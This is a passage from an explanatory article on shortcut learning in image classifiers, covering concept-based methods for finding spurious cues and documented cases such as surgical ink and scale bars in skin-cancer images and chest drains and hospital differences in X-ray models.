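# Using concepts to find and correct shortcut learning and spurious correlations

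## What is a shortcut, and how can a concept represent one inside a network?

Shortcut learning occurs when a model bases its predictions on a cue that accompanies the right answer in its training data but isn't part of what the answer means. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many cases. One image classifier (a model that sorts images into labelled classes) recognised cows by the grass they stood on, and another predicted pneumonia partly from a metal token that marked the hospital where the X-ray came from. Such a classifier scores well as long as the cue and the label occur together, but fails on a cow at the beach or a scan from a new hospital. One family of methods tries to find and remove these cues using concepts. A concept is a property that a person can name or recognise, such as "ruler" or "water in the background", and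 that corresponds to something measurable inside the network.

Separate research communities have given the same failure different names. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) bases its definitions on the task, which specifies what a classifier should use to make its decisions. Input features that are relevant to the label under that specification are core features. A correlation between an irrelevant feature and the label is a spurious correlation, however strong it is, and the irrelevant feature is then a spurious feature. A shortcut is a decision rule that exploits a spurious correlation, so it works on data like the training data but fails when the correlation changes.

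Some spurious correlations exist in the world. Waterbirds, for example, do spend more time near water. Other correlations come from how people gathered the data, as would happen if only the waterbird photographs carried a photographer's signature. An artifact is a spurious feature left by making or collecting an image, such as a signature, a ruler or a scanner trace. Habitat is less clearly spurious than a signature, since a different task could make it the core feature.

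Using a shortcut is also called "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reading the questioners' faces. Hans could not answer when he couldn't see their faces. In causal inference, a "confounder" is a common cause. For example, a bird's anatomy and abilities determine both where it lives and whether it counts as a waterbird, so they confound the relation between background and label. Many machine-learning papers instead call the background itself the confounder, which Steinmann and colleagues advise against.

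### The Waterbirds example

The standard test case is Waterbirds. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced this dataset, which was made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new landscapes. Each image is labelled "waterbird" or "landbird", and in the training set 95% of each kind appear on the matching background and 5% on the other one. A group is the set of samples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, here the background, so Waterbirds has four groups. The 4,795 training images are split into 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

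A classifier that uses only the background is right 95% of the time on new data with the same mix. On balanced data, where every group is the same size, its accuracy drops to 50%, no better than guessing. On the two minority groups, it scores 0%. Average accuracy on data with the same mix therefore hides the problem, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst (0% here).

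Real networks fall between the pure background rule and the intended rule. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network to convergence and measured 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% in the worst group, so it must have learned something about birds. A network trained for only one pass through the data had 93.8% average accuracy and 6.7% in the worst group, which is close to what the pure background rule would give.

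An ordinary test set cannot expose a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues showed why with a toy problem in which a network had to tell stars from moons. Stars always sat in the top right or bottom left corner, and moons in the other two. The network could classify them by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location, and all three rules pass a test drawn at random from the same data. Only testing with stars and moons in new places revealed that the network had learned location. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that shortcuts also affect the choice between models. When the validation data share the spurious correlation, a developer who picks the most accurate model may well be picking the one that uses the shortcut best.

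### Why training settles on the simpler cue

Standard training minimises the average error over all examples (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM), and nothing in that objective favours a core feature over a spurious one. Networks often rely on whichever is easier to learn. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a photograph of a car or a truck, so that either half alone was enough to predict the label. The networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle. Shuffling the digits among the images reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles changed almost nothing. In their synthetic data, the networks preferred the simple feature even when it predicted the label less well than the complex ones. How available a feature is to the network also matters. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*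 (2023) varied availability separately from how well a feature predicts the label, and found that networks can prefer a more available feature to a more predictive one.

A more quantitative account comes from Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat learning as compression: a learner must describe its rule in bits, and then pay extra bits for every label that the rule predicts badly. For a rule p and N training examples, the part of the cost that depends on the rule is

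cost(p) = L(p) + N · D(p)

where L(p) is the length of the rule's description and D(p) the average number of wasted bits per label. A background rule is short but wasteful. A rule about beaks and feathers is long and wastes little. With few examples the short rule is cheaper overall, and the core rule overtakes it when

N = [L(core) − L(shortcut)] / [D(shortcut) − D(core)].

In Waterbirds, a rule that predicts the label from the background with 95% confidence, and is right 95% of the time, needs about 0.29 extra bits to encode each label. A perfect rule based on the bird needs none. Over the 4,795 training images, the bird rule therefore gives a shorter total description only if the rule itself takes less than about 1,370 bits more to describe than the background rule.

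Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits with watermarks, where they could control how complex and how predictive each cue was. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The cues in this setting separate cleanly, though, and in practice networks shift gradually from one cue to another. The theory also implies that collecting more of the same data won't reliably fix shortcut learning. If a complicated spurious cue predicts the training labels better than the core feature does, enough data will eventually make that cue worth its added complexity, and the network will switch again, from the core feature to that cue.

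A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the core feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no minority examples. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94% on images of birds against a plain grey background. The network had learned to represent the bird, but the background had more influence on its predictions when the two conflicted. A concept is decodable if it can be read from a layer of the network and relied on if changing it changes the prediction, and neither property guarantees the other.

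### Four ways to locate a concept

A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which turns it into a list of numbers called activations. Each entry in the list is a unit, and the simplest idea is that a single unit may represent a concept. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes network dissection, which compares where a unit responds with where a concept appears in the image. The method found units that match "tree" in networks that had never had "tree" as a label. The matches are often loose. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) notes that even in the most interpretable network of the original tests, few units overlapped any concept by more than 4%, and that a match does not show that the network uses the unit. Several units may also share one concept, and one unit may respond to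 several unrelated things.

A direction avoids the need for a dedicated unit. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in a layer's activation space that stands for a concept. To get one for "ruler", an analyst gathers images with rulers and random images without, records the layer's activations for both sets, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The CAV, v, is the vector at right angles to the boundary, pointing to the ruler side. (Such a boundary can also pick up unrelated differences between the two sets, which later estimators try to avoid.)

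Finding a good boundary shows only that rulers are decodable. To test the effect on a class such as "melanoma", Kim and colleagues compute how the class score h responds to a small step along v from an image's activations a(x):

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of the class's inputs for which that response is positive. With X as the set of inputs that carry the class label,

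TCAV score = |{x ∈ X : S(x) > 0}| / |X|.

A score of 0.9 means that a step toward "ruler" raises the melanoma score for nine in ten melanoma images. The size of the rise is not measured, because the formula counts only signs. Even a random set of images yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with fresh random images each time. They keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

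To use a CAV, an analyst must already suspect a particular concept, such as rulers. A sparse autoencoder doesn't require a list of concepts in advance. It is a second network that learns to represent a layer's activations using a few active units out of many, and to reconstruct the original activations from those units. A penalty on total activity keeps most units at zero. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the method to image models. Someone still has to work out what each unit responds to. For a known spurious cue, *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) averages each unit's activation over images with the cue and over images without it, and sets the unit to zero if the gap exceeds a threshold.

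A concept bottleneck model has concepts built in from the start. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) defines its prediction as f(g(x)), where g scores a fixed set of concepts in the image x and f predicts the label from those scores alone. The paper's knee X-ray model scored ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and graded arthritis from the scores. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artifact can correct that score, and the grade changes accordingly. Compared with a standard network, the bottleneck model lost no accuracy on the X-rays, but on 200 bird species the best bottleneck model had an error of 19.9%, against 17.5% for the standard network.

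If "ruler" is one of the concepts, a shortcut through it is visible in f. A shortcut inside g is harder to detect, because a score named "bone spur" may depend on something else that tends to occur with bone spurs. Koh and colleagues concede that skewed validation data would hide this. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) traced concept scores back to the input image and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful in it.

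These representations are used alongside relevance maps and vision-language models. A relevance map assigns each pixel a share of a single prediction, which shows where the evidence is, but a person has to identify what it is. A vision-language model learns from images and text together, and can score how well a phrase fits an image or describe the image in words. These models also take shortcuts. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tested 194 of them and found that scaling alone does not sufficiently reduce bias.

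### Datasets and two corrections without concepts

Besides Waterbirds, four image collections recur in this research. CelebA contains celebrity faces, and the usual task is to predict blond hair, with gender as the spurious feature. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. ISIC is an archive of close-up photographs of skin lesions, used to train melanoma classifiers. CheXpert is a large set of chest X-rays from Stanford with labels for common findings. ImageNet holds over a million photographs in a thousand classes. Most of its pictures of a "tench", a fish, also show the angler holding it.

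Two standard corrections use no concepts and serve as the yardstick for methods that do. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large networks, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is currently worst:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of (average loss of the model θ on g)

Group DRO alone left worst-group accuracy on CelebA unchanged at 41.1%. A large network can fit every training image perfectly, including the rare ones, and then no group is left to prioritise. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early to keep the network from memorising the rare images, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 88.3%.

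Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network has usually already learned the core feature, so their method, deep feature reweighting, retrains only the last layer. The new layer is fitted on a small dataset in which all groups are the same size. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The gains are not directly comparable with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who started from a much lower worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that the corrected models remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

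Both methods also need group labels for at least some images, so somebody must already know the spurious feature and which images contain it. Concepts can supply that knowledge. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) organises the work as a four-step loop called Reveal2Revise. In skin images, for example, sticking plasters appear mostly beside harmless lesions. First, the developer finds this cue by looking for images or units where the network behaves oddly and showing them to a dermatologist. Second, the developer represents the cue by fitting a CAV to the few known plaster images. The CAV can be used to rank all the other images by how far their activations point along it, and people check the top of the list, fix the labels and refit the CAV. Third, the developer corrects the network by editing, pruning or retraining it. Fourth, the developer re-tests the network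 on images where plasters and diagnosis no longer go together, and starts again if another cue has taken the plaster's place.

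## What do skin-cancer classifiers rely on besides the lesion?

Doctors examine suspicious moles through a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens with its own light. Photographs taken through it (dermoscopic images) often show surgical ink, rulers, hair or gel bubbles as well as the lesion. These artifacts may correlate with the diagnosis in the training data, and they may change a classifier's output. They may also lead a doctor to misdiagnose a patient, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

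### Ink, scale bars and dark corners

The most direct way to find out whether a classifier responds to an artifact is to photograph the same lesion with and without it. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, did this to test a network approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images. They photographed 130 lesions (107 harmless moles, or nevi, and 23 melanomas) with and without marks from a violet surgical pen. They also cropped the images to remove the ink.

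In the results below, sensitivity is the share of melanomas that the network flags, and specificity is the share of nevi that it does not flag. The AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the chance that a random melanoma gets a higher score than a random nevus, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | Nevi wrongly flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
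| Marked with ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

Blue ink markings more than tripled the false alarms. The AUC fell much less than the specificity, which suggests that the ink raised most scores together. Melanomas still tended to score higher than nevi, but many nevi crossed the fixed threshold for a warning. Heat maps of the network's evidence also linked the false alarms to the markings.

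The network did better on cropped images than on images that never had ink, so removing the ink cannot fully explain the improvement from cropping. Either something else around the lesion had been raising the scores, or the network does better when the lesion fills the frame. Winkler and colleagues suggest that the network responds to ink because markings may have been more common in the melanoma images used for training.

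A second study, *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (Winkler, Sies and colleagues, 2021), tested scale bars, which show the size of a lesion. It digitally added six designs from different manufacturers to images of 130 lesions, again 107 nevi and 23 melanomas. The network was FotoFinder's commercial product Moleanalyzer-Pro, by then trained on more than 150,000 images. Without a scale bar, it had a sensitivity of 87.0% and a specificity of 87.9%. Four of the six bars cut specificity to between 0% and 43.9%, while sensitivity did not change significantly. With the worst bar, the network flagged all 107 nevi as malignant and still missed at least one melanoma. Two bars also reduced the AUC significantly, one of them to 0.520, barely better than guessing.

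The other two designs did not significantly reduce specificity. A developer who tests a classifier with only one type of ruler could therefore wrongly conclude that rulers do not affect it.

Dark corners, the black rim that a dermatoscope's tube can leave around an image, had a smaller effect. Sies, Winkler and colleagues (2021), in *Dark corner artefact and diagnostic performance of a market-approved neural network*, added small, medium and large rims to images of 60 malignant and 173 benign lesions and ran them through the same product. Small and medium rims made little difference, but large ones reduced specificity from 96.5% to 87.9%, or from 6 false alarms to 21. The AUC did not change because, as with the ink, scores rose past the threshold but stayed in the same order.

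Some of these changes could be ordinary noise, since no two photographs of a mole are identical. A more recent paper by Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues, *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, tested Moleanalyzer-Pro on 2,744 images of 385 lesions, varying only the zoom and rotation or retaking the picture. The product had a sensitivity of 91.9% and a specificity of 87.8% on the first images, and its classification changed in 7.5% of repeats. In the ink study, at least 41 of the 107 nevi (38%) must have gone from cleared to flagged, so ink had a much larger effect than retaking the picture. The newer study did not add ink or scale bars, so its results don't show whether the product still responds to them.

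Research networks may be less sensitive to artifacts than the commercial product. Katsch, Rinner and Tschandl, in *Comparison of convolutional neural network architectures for robustness against common artefacts*, pasted artifacts onto images from HAM10000, a public collection of dermoscopic images, and tested three types of network on them. When every test image had an artifact, the area under the precision-recall curve (another measure of how well the scores separate the classes) fell by only 0.011 to 0.045. The losses became significant only when at least 40% of the images contained artifacts. Mask R-CNN, a network that also outlines the objects it classifies, lost the least. Part of this difference from the commercial product may come from the choice of measure, because a measure based on ranking misses most of the damage when an artifact raises all scores together.

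Katsch and colleagues also pasted artifacts onto the training images of only one class, and performance again dropped. The experiment shows how a correlation in the training data can make a classifier respond to an artifact.

### How artifacts come to correlate with the diagnosis

Surgical ink often marks a lesion that a doctor plans to cut out. In a collection that mixes removed lesions with harmless ones that didn't need removal, ink can therefore correlate with melanoma. In *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, Polesie, Gillstedt and colleagues (2021) trained a network to tell melanomas that had grown into deeper skin from those that had not, and kept images with surgical markings. They argue that the markings were probably less of a problem because every lesion in their data required removal, but they concede a theoretical risk that doctors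 outline thick, suspicious-looking melanomas more often.

Other artifacts, such as sticking plasters and coloured calibration patches, accompany benign lesions. In the ISIC images used in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (Nauta, Walsh et al., 2022), the patches appeared only beside benign lesions. A network trained on those images can lower its error by treating a patch as evidence that a lesion is benign.

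Researchers disagree about how strong such correlations are across the archive. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) hand-labelled 2,594 ISIC images and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection, for seven artifacts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. They found only modest correlations between each artifact and malignancy. By contrast, *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) cites earlier work by Mikołajczyk and colleagues that found a strong correlation between the type of lesion and artifacts such as black frames and ruler marks.

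Both findings can be right, because ISIC is a growing archive with images from many clinics and devices, and Bissoto and colleagues labelled a small part of it. A correlation's strength can vary between subsets, so a developer has to measure it in the images used to train the model.

A dataset can contain shortcuts even when each artifact correlates only weakly with the diagnosis. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that a network might combine many weak cues into one strong one. But they think it more likely that the important cues are hard for people to see, such as slight differences in equipment or procedure between clinics, which a list of seven visible artifacts would miss.

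Networks can easily detect the visible artifacts. When Bissoto and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each one, the AUCs on ISIC ranged from 0.853 for gel bubbles to 0.982 for rulers and patches, and from 0.713 to 0.979 with 90% of the image covered. These results do not show that a melanoma classifier relies on the artifacts. A positive result in a concept-based audit does not necessarily show reliance either. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) inserted artifacts into skin images and found that common concept tests flagged some that the model had never seen in training.

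### Training with the lesion hidden

Another experiment measures how much diagnostic information lies outside the lesion, without listing the artifacts first. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, removed the medically useful parts of the images in stages and trained a new network at each stage. First they blacked out the lesion but left its outline. Next they covered it with a black rectangle, which hid the shape of its border. Finally they enlarged the rectangle to 250 by 250 pixels in a 299 by 299 image, which covered about 70% of the picture and hid the size of most lesions.

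Bissoto and colleagues trained classifiers on ISIC and tested them on both ISIC and the Atlas. In the 2020 study, they repeated both experiments after replacing everything outside the lesion with the average of the training images. The table gives the AUCs.

| Training and test images | Full image | Lesion blacked out | Rectangle | Large rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC | 0.863 | 0.773 | 0.771 | 0.711 |
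| ISIC, averaged background | 0.815 | 0.727 | 0.670 | 0.598 |
| ISIC to Atlas | 0.835 | 0.723 | 0.713 | 0.715 |
| ISIC to Atlas, averaged background | 0.771 | 0.690 | 0.672 | 0.641 |

With the large rectangle covering the lesion, the network still reached an AUC of 0.711 on ISIC, while a network that Bissoto and colleagues trained on completely blank images as a check scored 0.5. The images therefore contain a good deal of information about the label in places where a dermatologist would not look for it. For comparison, Bissoto and colleagues cite a benchmark in which 157 German dermatologists reached an AUC of 0.67 on 100 dermoscopic images with the lesions visible. The doctors and the network judged different images, so this comparison doesn't show that a network without the lesion beats a dermatologist.

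The rectangle itself may supply part of that information. It was centred on the lesion and grew when a lesion was too big for it, so its position and size could reveal something about the lesion underneath. When the background was averaged as well, little besides the rectangle could differ between images, yet the AUC on ISIC was still 0.598, nearly half of the original margin over guessing. Bissoto and colleagues also found that networks trained with rectangles grouped images largely by the lesion's size and position.

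The cues also worked across datasets. A network trained on ISIC with the large rectangle reached 0.715 on the Atlas, so the two datasets probably share some spurious correlations. Testing on a second dataset is a common way to check for shortcuts, but it doesn't detect those that work on both datasets.

The 2019 study then added medical information instead of removing it. For each ISIC image, Bissoto and colleagues gave the network an additional map of five features that dermatologists look for, such as streaks and pigment networks. The extra map did not improve performance. A network given only the maps did worse than one given only the skin around a hidden lesion. The researchers suspect that biases in the dataset prevent networks from learning useful medical correlations, although the maps were also less detailed than the descriptions dermatologists use.

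None of this establishes what an ordinary classifier does when it can see the lesion. A network given only the background has to use it, but the lesion may be more useful when the full image is available. Even for images with the lesion in full view, averaging the background lowered the AUC from 0.863 to 0.815, which is consistent with some use of the surroundings. But Bissoto and colleagues point out that skin around a lesion can contain legitimate evidence, so we can't attribute the whole loss to shortcuts.

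### Making the correlations reverse

The 2020 study used what Bissoto and colleagues call trap sets to test whether a network relies on artifacts when given the whole image. Trap sets split the images so that artifacts correlate with malignancy more strongly than usual in the training set and in the opposite direction in the test set. A classifier that uses the artifacts then does well in training and badly on the test set.

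The standard networks did poorly on the trap test. ResNet-18, a small image classifier, had an AUC of 0.447, worse than guessing, and the larger Inception-v4 reached 0.526. Networks will therefore use these artifacts if the correlation is strong enough. Bissoto and colleagues strengthened the correlation on purpose, so the result doesn't estimate how much a classifier trained on the ordinary data relies on the artifacts.

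They then tried to remove this reliance with a training method called Learning Not to Learn. After normal training, they added seven classifiers to detect the seven artifacts from the network's internal features. They reversed the training signal from these classifiers before it reached the shared layers, which pushed those layers to make the artifacts harder to detect while the network continued to learn the diagnosis.

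The method raised the AUC of ResNet-18 on the trap test only from 0.447 to 0.514. Averaging the background reached 0.624, but reduced performance on the Atlas from 0.722 to 0.705. It also leaves in any hair, bubbles and rulers that lie across the lesion. Bissoto and colleagues concluded that the debiasing methods of the time were not ready for skin images, and that the correction has to be made in the network's internal features instead of in the pixels.

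Outside the trap test, Learning Not to Learn raised ResNet-18's AUC on the Atlas from 0.722 to 0.760 for dermoscopic images and from 0.658 to 0.682 for ordinary close-up photographs. The best result on close-ups, 0.701, came from a much deeper network, ResNet-152. Bissoto and colleagues give no result for that network without debiasing, so its depth may account for some of the gain.

Nauta and colleagues tested a single artifact, coloured patches, in more natural conditions. They trained a standard classifier on unaltered ISIC images, in which patches appeared only beside benign lesions. When they pasted patches into images of malignant lesions, the classifier called significantly more of those lesions benign. They also digitally removed patches from benign images, filled the gaps with skin, and found that the "benign" predictions had partly depended on the patches. To correct this, they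 removed the patches from the training images in the same way and retrained the classifier. Other researchers have instead penalised a network when its explanations relied on the patches, or rewritten its decision rule directly.

The error that Nauta and colleagues produced is more dangerous than the one caused by ink, because a coloured patch made a cancer look harmless to the classifier. Ink and scale bars mostly made harmless moles look suspicious.

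### Putting words to the cues

All of these insertion tests start with an artifact that somebody already suspects, but a network may have learned a cue that nobody has listed. Bissoto and colleagues looked at which images their ordinary classifier treated as similar. They found that it responded to oval silhouettes, which could come from dark corners, gel bubbles, ink or the border of a large lesion, and did not seem to detect dark corners or ink as such. Because this cue is partly medical, removing it would also remove some information about the lesion. Pahde and colleagues warn of a similar problem with colour, because a network's representation of colour patterns in a lesion may be entangled with natural variation in skin tone.

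For their 2023 study *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the physician's expertise*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used a generative model to alter skin images until a classifier changed its prediction. Dermatologists compared versions of these images, called counterfactuals, and described what had changed. Across five classifiers, some of the differences were medically sensible, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion, but others were not, including the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

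Colour balance depends on the camera and the lighting, so it is the kind of hard-to-see equipment difference that Bissoto and colleagues had suspected. The method can reveal such a cue without anyone listing it in advance. It gives stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the image changes the classifier's output. However, one counterfactual can alter several things at once, and when it does, a separate test is needed to measure how much each one matters.

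MONET, short for "medical concept retriever", is a vision-language model trained on 105,550 dermatology images paired with text from medical publications. Kim, Gadgil and colleagues presented it in 2024 in *Transparent medical image AI via an image–text foundation model grounded in medical literature*. It can score images for both medical concepts and artifacts described in words, so an auditor can check thousands of images for either without labelling them by hand.

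An auditor can compare the concept scores of malignant and benign images to find correlations in a dataset, or compare a classifier's correct and incorrect predictions to see what its errors have in common. A concept that is frequent among the errors is a good candidate for a shortcut, but it could also just accompany the real cause. To show that the classifier relies on an artifact, the auditor still has to change the artifact and check whether the prediction changes, as Winkler and colleagues did with ink.

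### Do artifacts lead to wrong diagnoses?

A classifier's false alarm could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. ISIC Archive's *Repeated Dermoscopic Images of Melanocytic Lesions* describes a study of two commercial networks in which doctors took a biopsy if they suspected melanoma or if a network gave two elevated risk scores in a row. Ink or a scale bar that appears in both images could raise both scores, so repeating the image would offer little protection against this kind of error.

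The number of unnecessary biopsies could be large, because most moles are harmless. Suppose a clinic checks 1,000 lesions, 10 of them melanomas, and the network performs as it did in the 2019 ink study. It would wrongly flag about 157 harmless lesions if none were marked with ink, and about 537 if all were. These figures are only illustrative, because clinics would not normally mark every mole before photographing it, and a doctor can overrule the network's score.

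Winkler, Sies and their colleagues measured the network's scores on prepared images, and Nauta and colleagues pasted the patches into their images. None of these studies followed a patient whose treatment changed because of an artifact. They show that an artifact can make a classifier wrong, but not how often this happens in practice or how often a doctor misses the error.

Studies in ordinary clinics measure real performance but do not isolate the cause of the errors. Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, tested Moleanalyzer-Pro in two Australian skin-cancer clinics on 373 lesions that doctors had found suspicious enough to biopsy. The network flagged 72 of the 114 melanomas, a sensitivity of 63.2%, and wrongly flagged 120 of the 259 other lesions, a specificity of 53.7%. American and European studies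 of the same product had reported sensitivities between 81.6% and 97.1%.

The doctors requested the score only after the consultation, so the 42 missed melanomas did not affect anyone's care. Miller and colleagues did not test for artifacts. The lesions were also hard to classify, because doctors had already judged all of them suspicious and most of the melanomas were at the earliest stage. Poor performance on these lesions does not by itself point to a shortcut.

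The patients' skin may be part of the explanation. *Implementation of artificial intelligence for the detection of cutaneous melanoma*, an earlier Australian study of the product, also found lower accuracy than expected. Researchers consulted for that study speculated that FotoFinder had trained the network in Germany on skin with little sun damage. If so, the network may rely on the surrounding skin in a way that fails on sun-damaged patients, but it may equally have been trained on too few lesions of the kind common in Australia. At the time, nobody had compared the two types of skin directly, and FotoFinder was collecting more images of sun-damaged skin to improve the network.

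The 2025 study provides little evidence about darker skin. Almost all of its 325 patients had skin types I to III on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (very fair) to VI (very dark), and only one had type IV. Any difference in accuracy between skin tones would also need the same follow-up as the Australian results, because a classifier may do worse on a group without using a shortcut.

Winkler and colleagues recommend keeping ink and scale bars out of images meant for the network. On its *Moleanalyzer pro* page, FotoFinder now also advertises a relevance map, available in the online version, to help doctors see whether artifacts influenced the score. The map could help a doctor notice the influence of a ruler, but it is less useful for a cue such as colour balance, which has no specific location in the image.

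## Which shortcuts have been documented in radiology and other medical imaging?

Whether a concept can capture a cue in a medical image depends largely on whether people can see it. Anyone can point to a chest drain or a metal tag and label it. People can also name a change in brightness or sharpness, but it affects the whole image instead of one spot. Pahde and colleagues make the same distinction between objects, such as rulers and pacemakers, and colour and brightness shifts that have no location. Hospitals and laboratories also leave traces in images that no reader notices. In the best-known cases, doctors exposed the shortcut by reviewing errors or researchers exposed it by changing the test data, and concept-based methods mostly confirmed what people already suspected.

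### Chest drains

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain, and then labelled the test set for drains. The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

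Doctors insert a drain to treat a pneumothorax, so its presence shows that somebody has already made the diagnosis. The patients who most need the network's help have no drain yet, and their condition can be life-threatening, whereas a treated pneumothorax is usually benign. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothoraces had drains, so a network that relied only on drains would find those cases and miss all the untreated ones.

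Testing at another hospital may not reveal the problem, because other hospitals use drains too. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) had already warned in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* that a network relying on drains could miss new patients in an emergency department.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also checked whether an algorithm could have found the drains without a radiologist. They grouped the pneumothorax images by the network's internal features and compared a group with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group. The same method failed on X-rays of limbs, where it barely separated images with metal implants from the rest. Even when the groups differ, a person has to look at the images and recognise what distinguishes them.

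A difference in accuracy does not prove that the network responds to the drain, because treated patients may differ in other ways. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) adds some evidence. It applied slice discovery, an automatic search for subsets with unusual error rates, to two chest X-ray datasets. The networks gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with drains, even when the patient had no pneumothorax. The researchers based their hypothesis partly on earlier work, which this result confirmed.

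The problem persists in newer models. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) tested a pneumothorax classifier built on MedImageInsight, a large network pre-trained on medical images. On a test set balanced for drains, the classifier's scores were too high in one drain group and too low in the other.

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on 17 successive stages of the image network in MedCLIP, a medical vision-language model. The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.840 among images with drains and 0.812 among images without. This gap is small, but each figure covers only images with drains or only images without, so the drain could not help to separate the classes. The classifiers' confidence diverged between images with and without drains only in the late stages. The drain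 labels were also unreliable. An earlier network had produced the labels for patients without a pneumothorax, and three of the five images that the researchers inspected showed a drain that the label had missed.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) comes closer to discovering shortcuts through concepts. The researchers trained a classifier on 1,152 X-rays, half with both a pneumothorax and a drain and half with neither. An AI agent then judged which of the network's internal features marked a cue that was not itself evidence of pneumothorax. This agent's instructions did not mention drains, while a second agent looked specifically for tubes and lines. Because the researchers had built the shortcut into the data, the experiment does not show that an agent would find one nobody suspects.

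### Hospital tags and printed text

Zech and colleagues studied pneumonia detection with 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems: NIH, Mount Sinai in New York and Indiana University. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two systems, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking patients by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set. The network's AUC was only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone.

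To test whether the network was using the difference between hospitals, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the rates at the two hospitals varied from set to set. The table gives the AUCs of networks trained on each set.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on the same two systems | AUC at Indiana |
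|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

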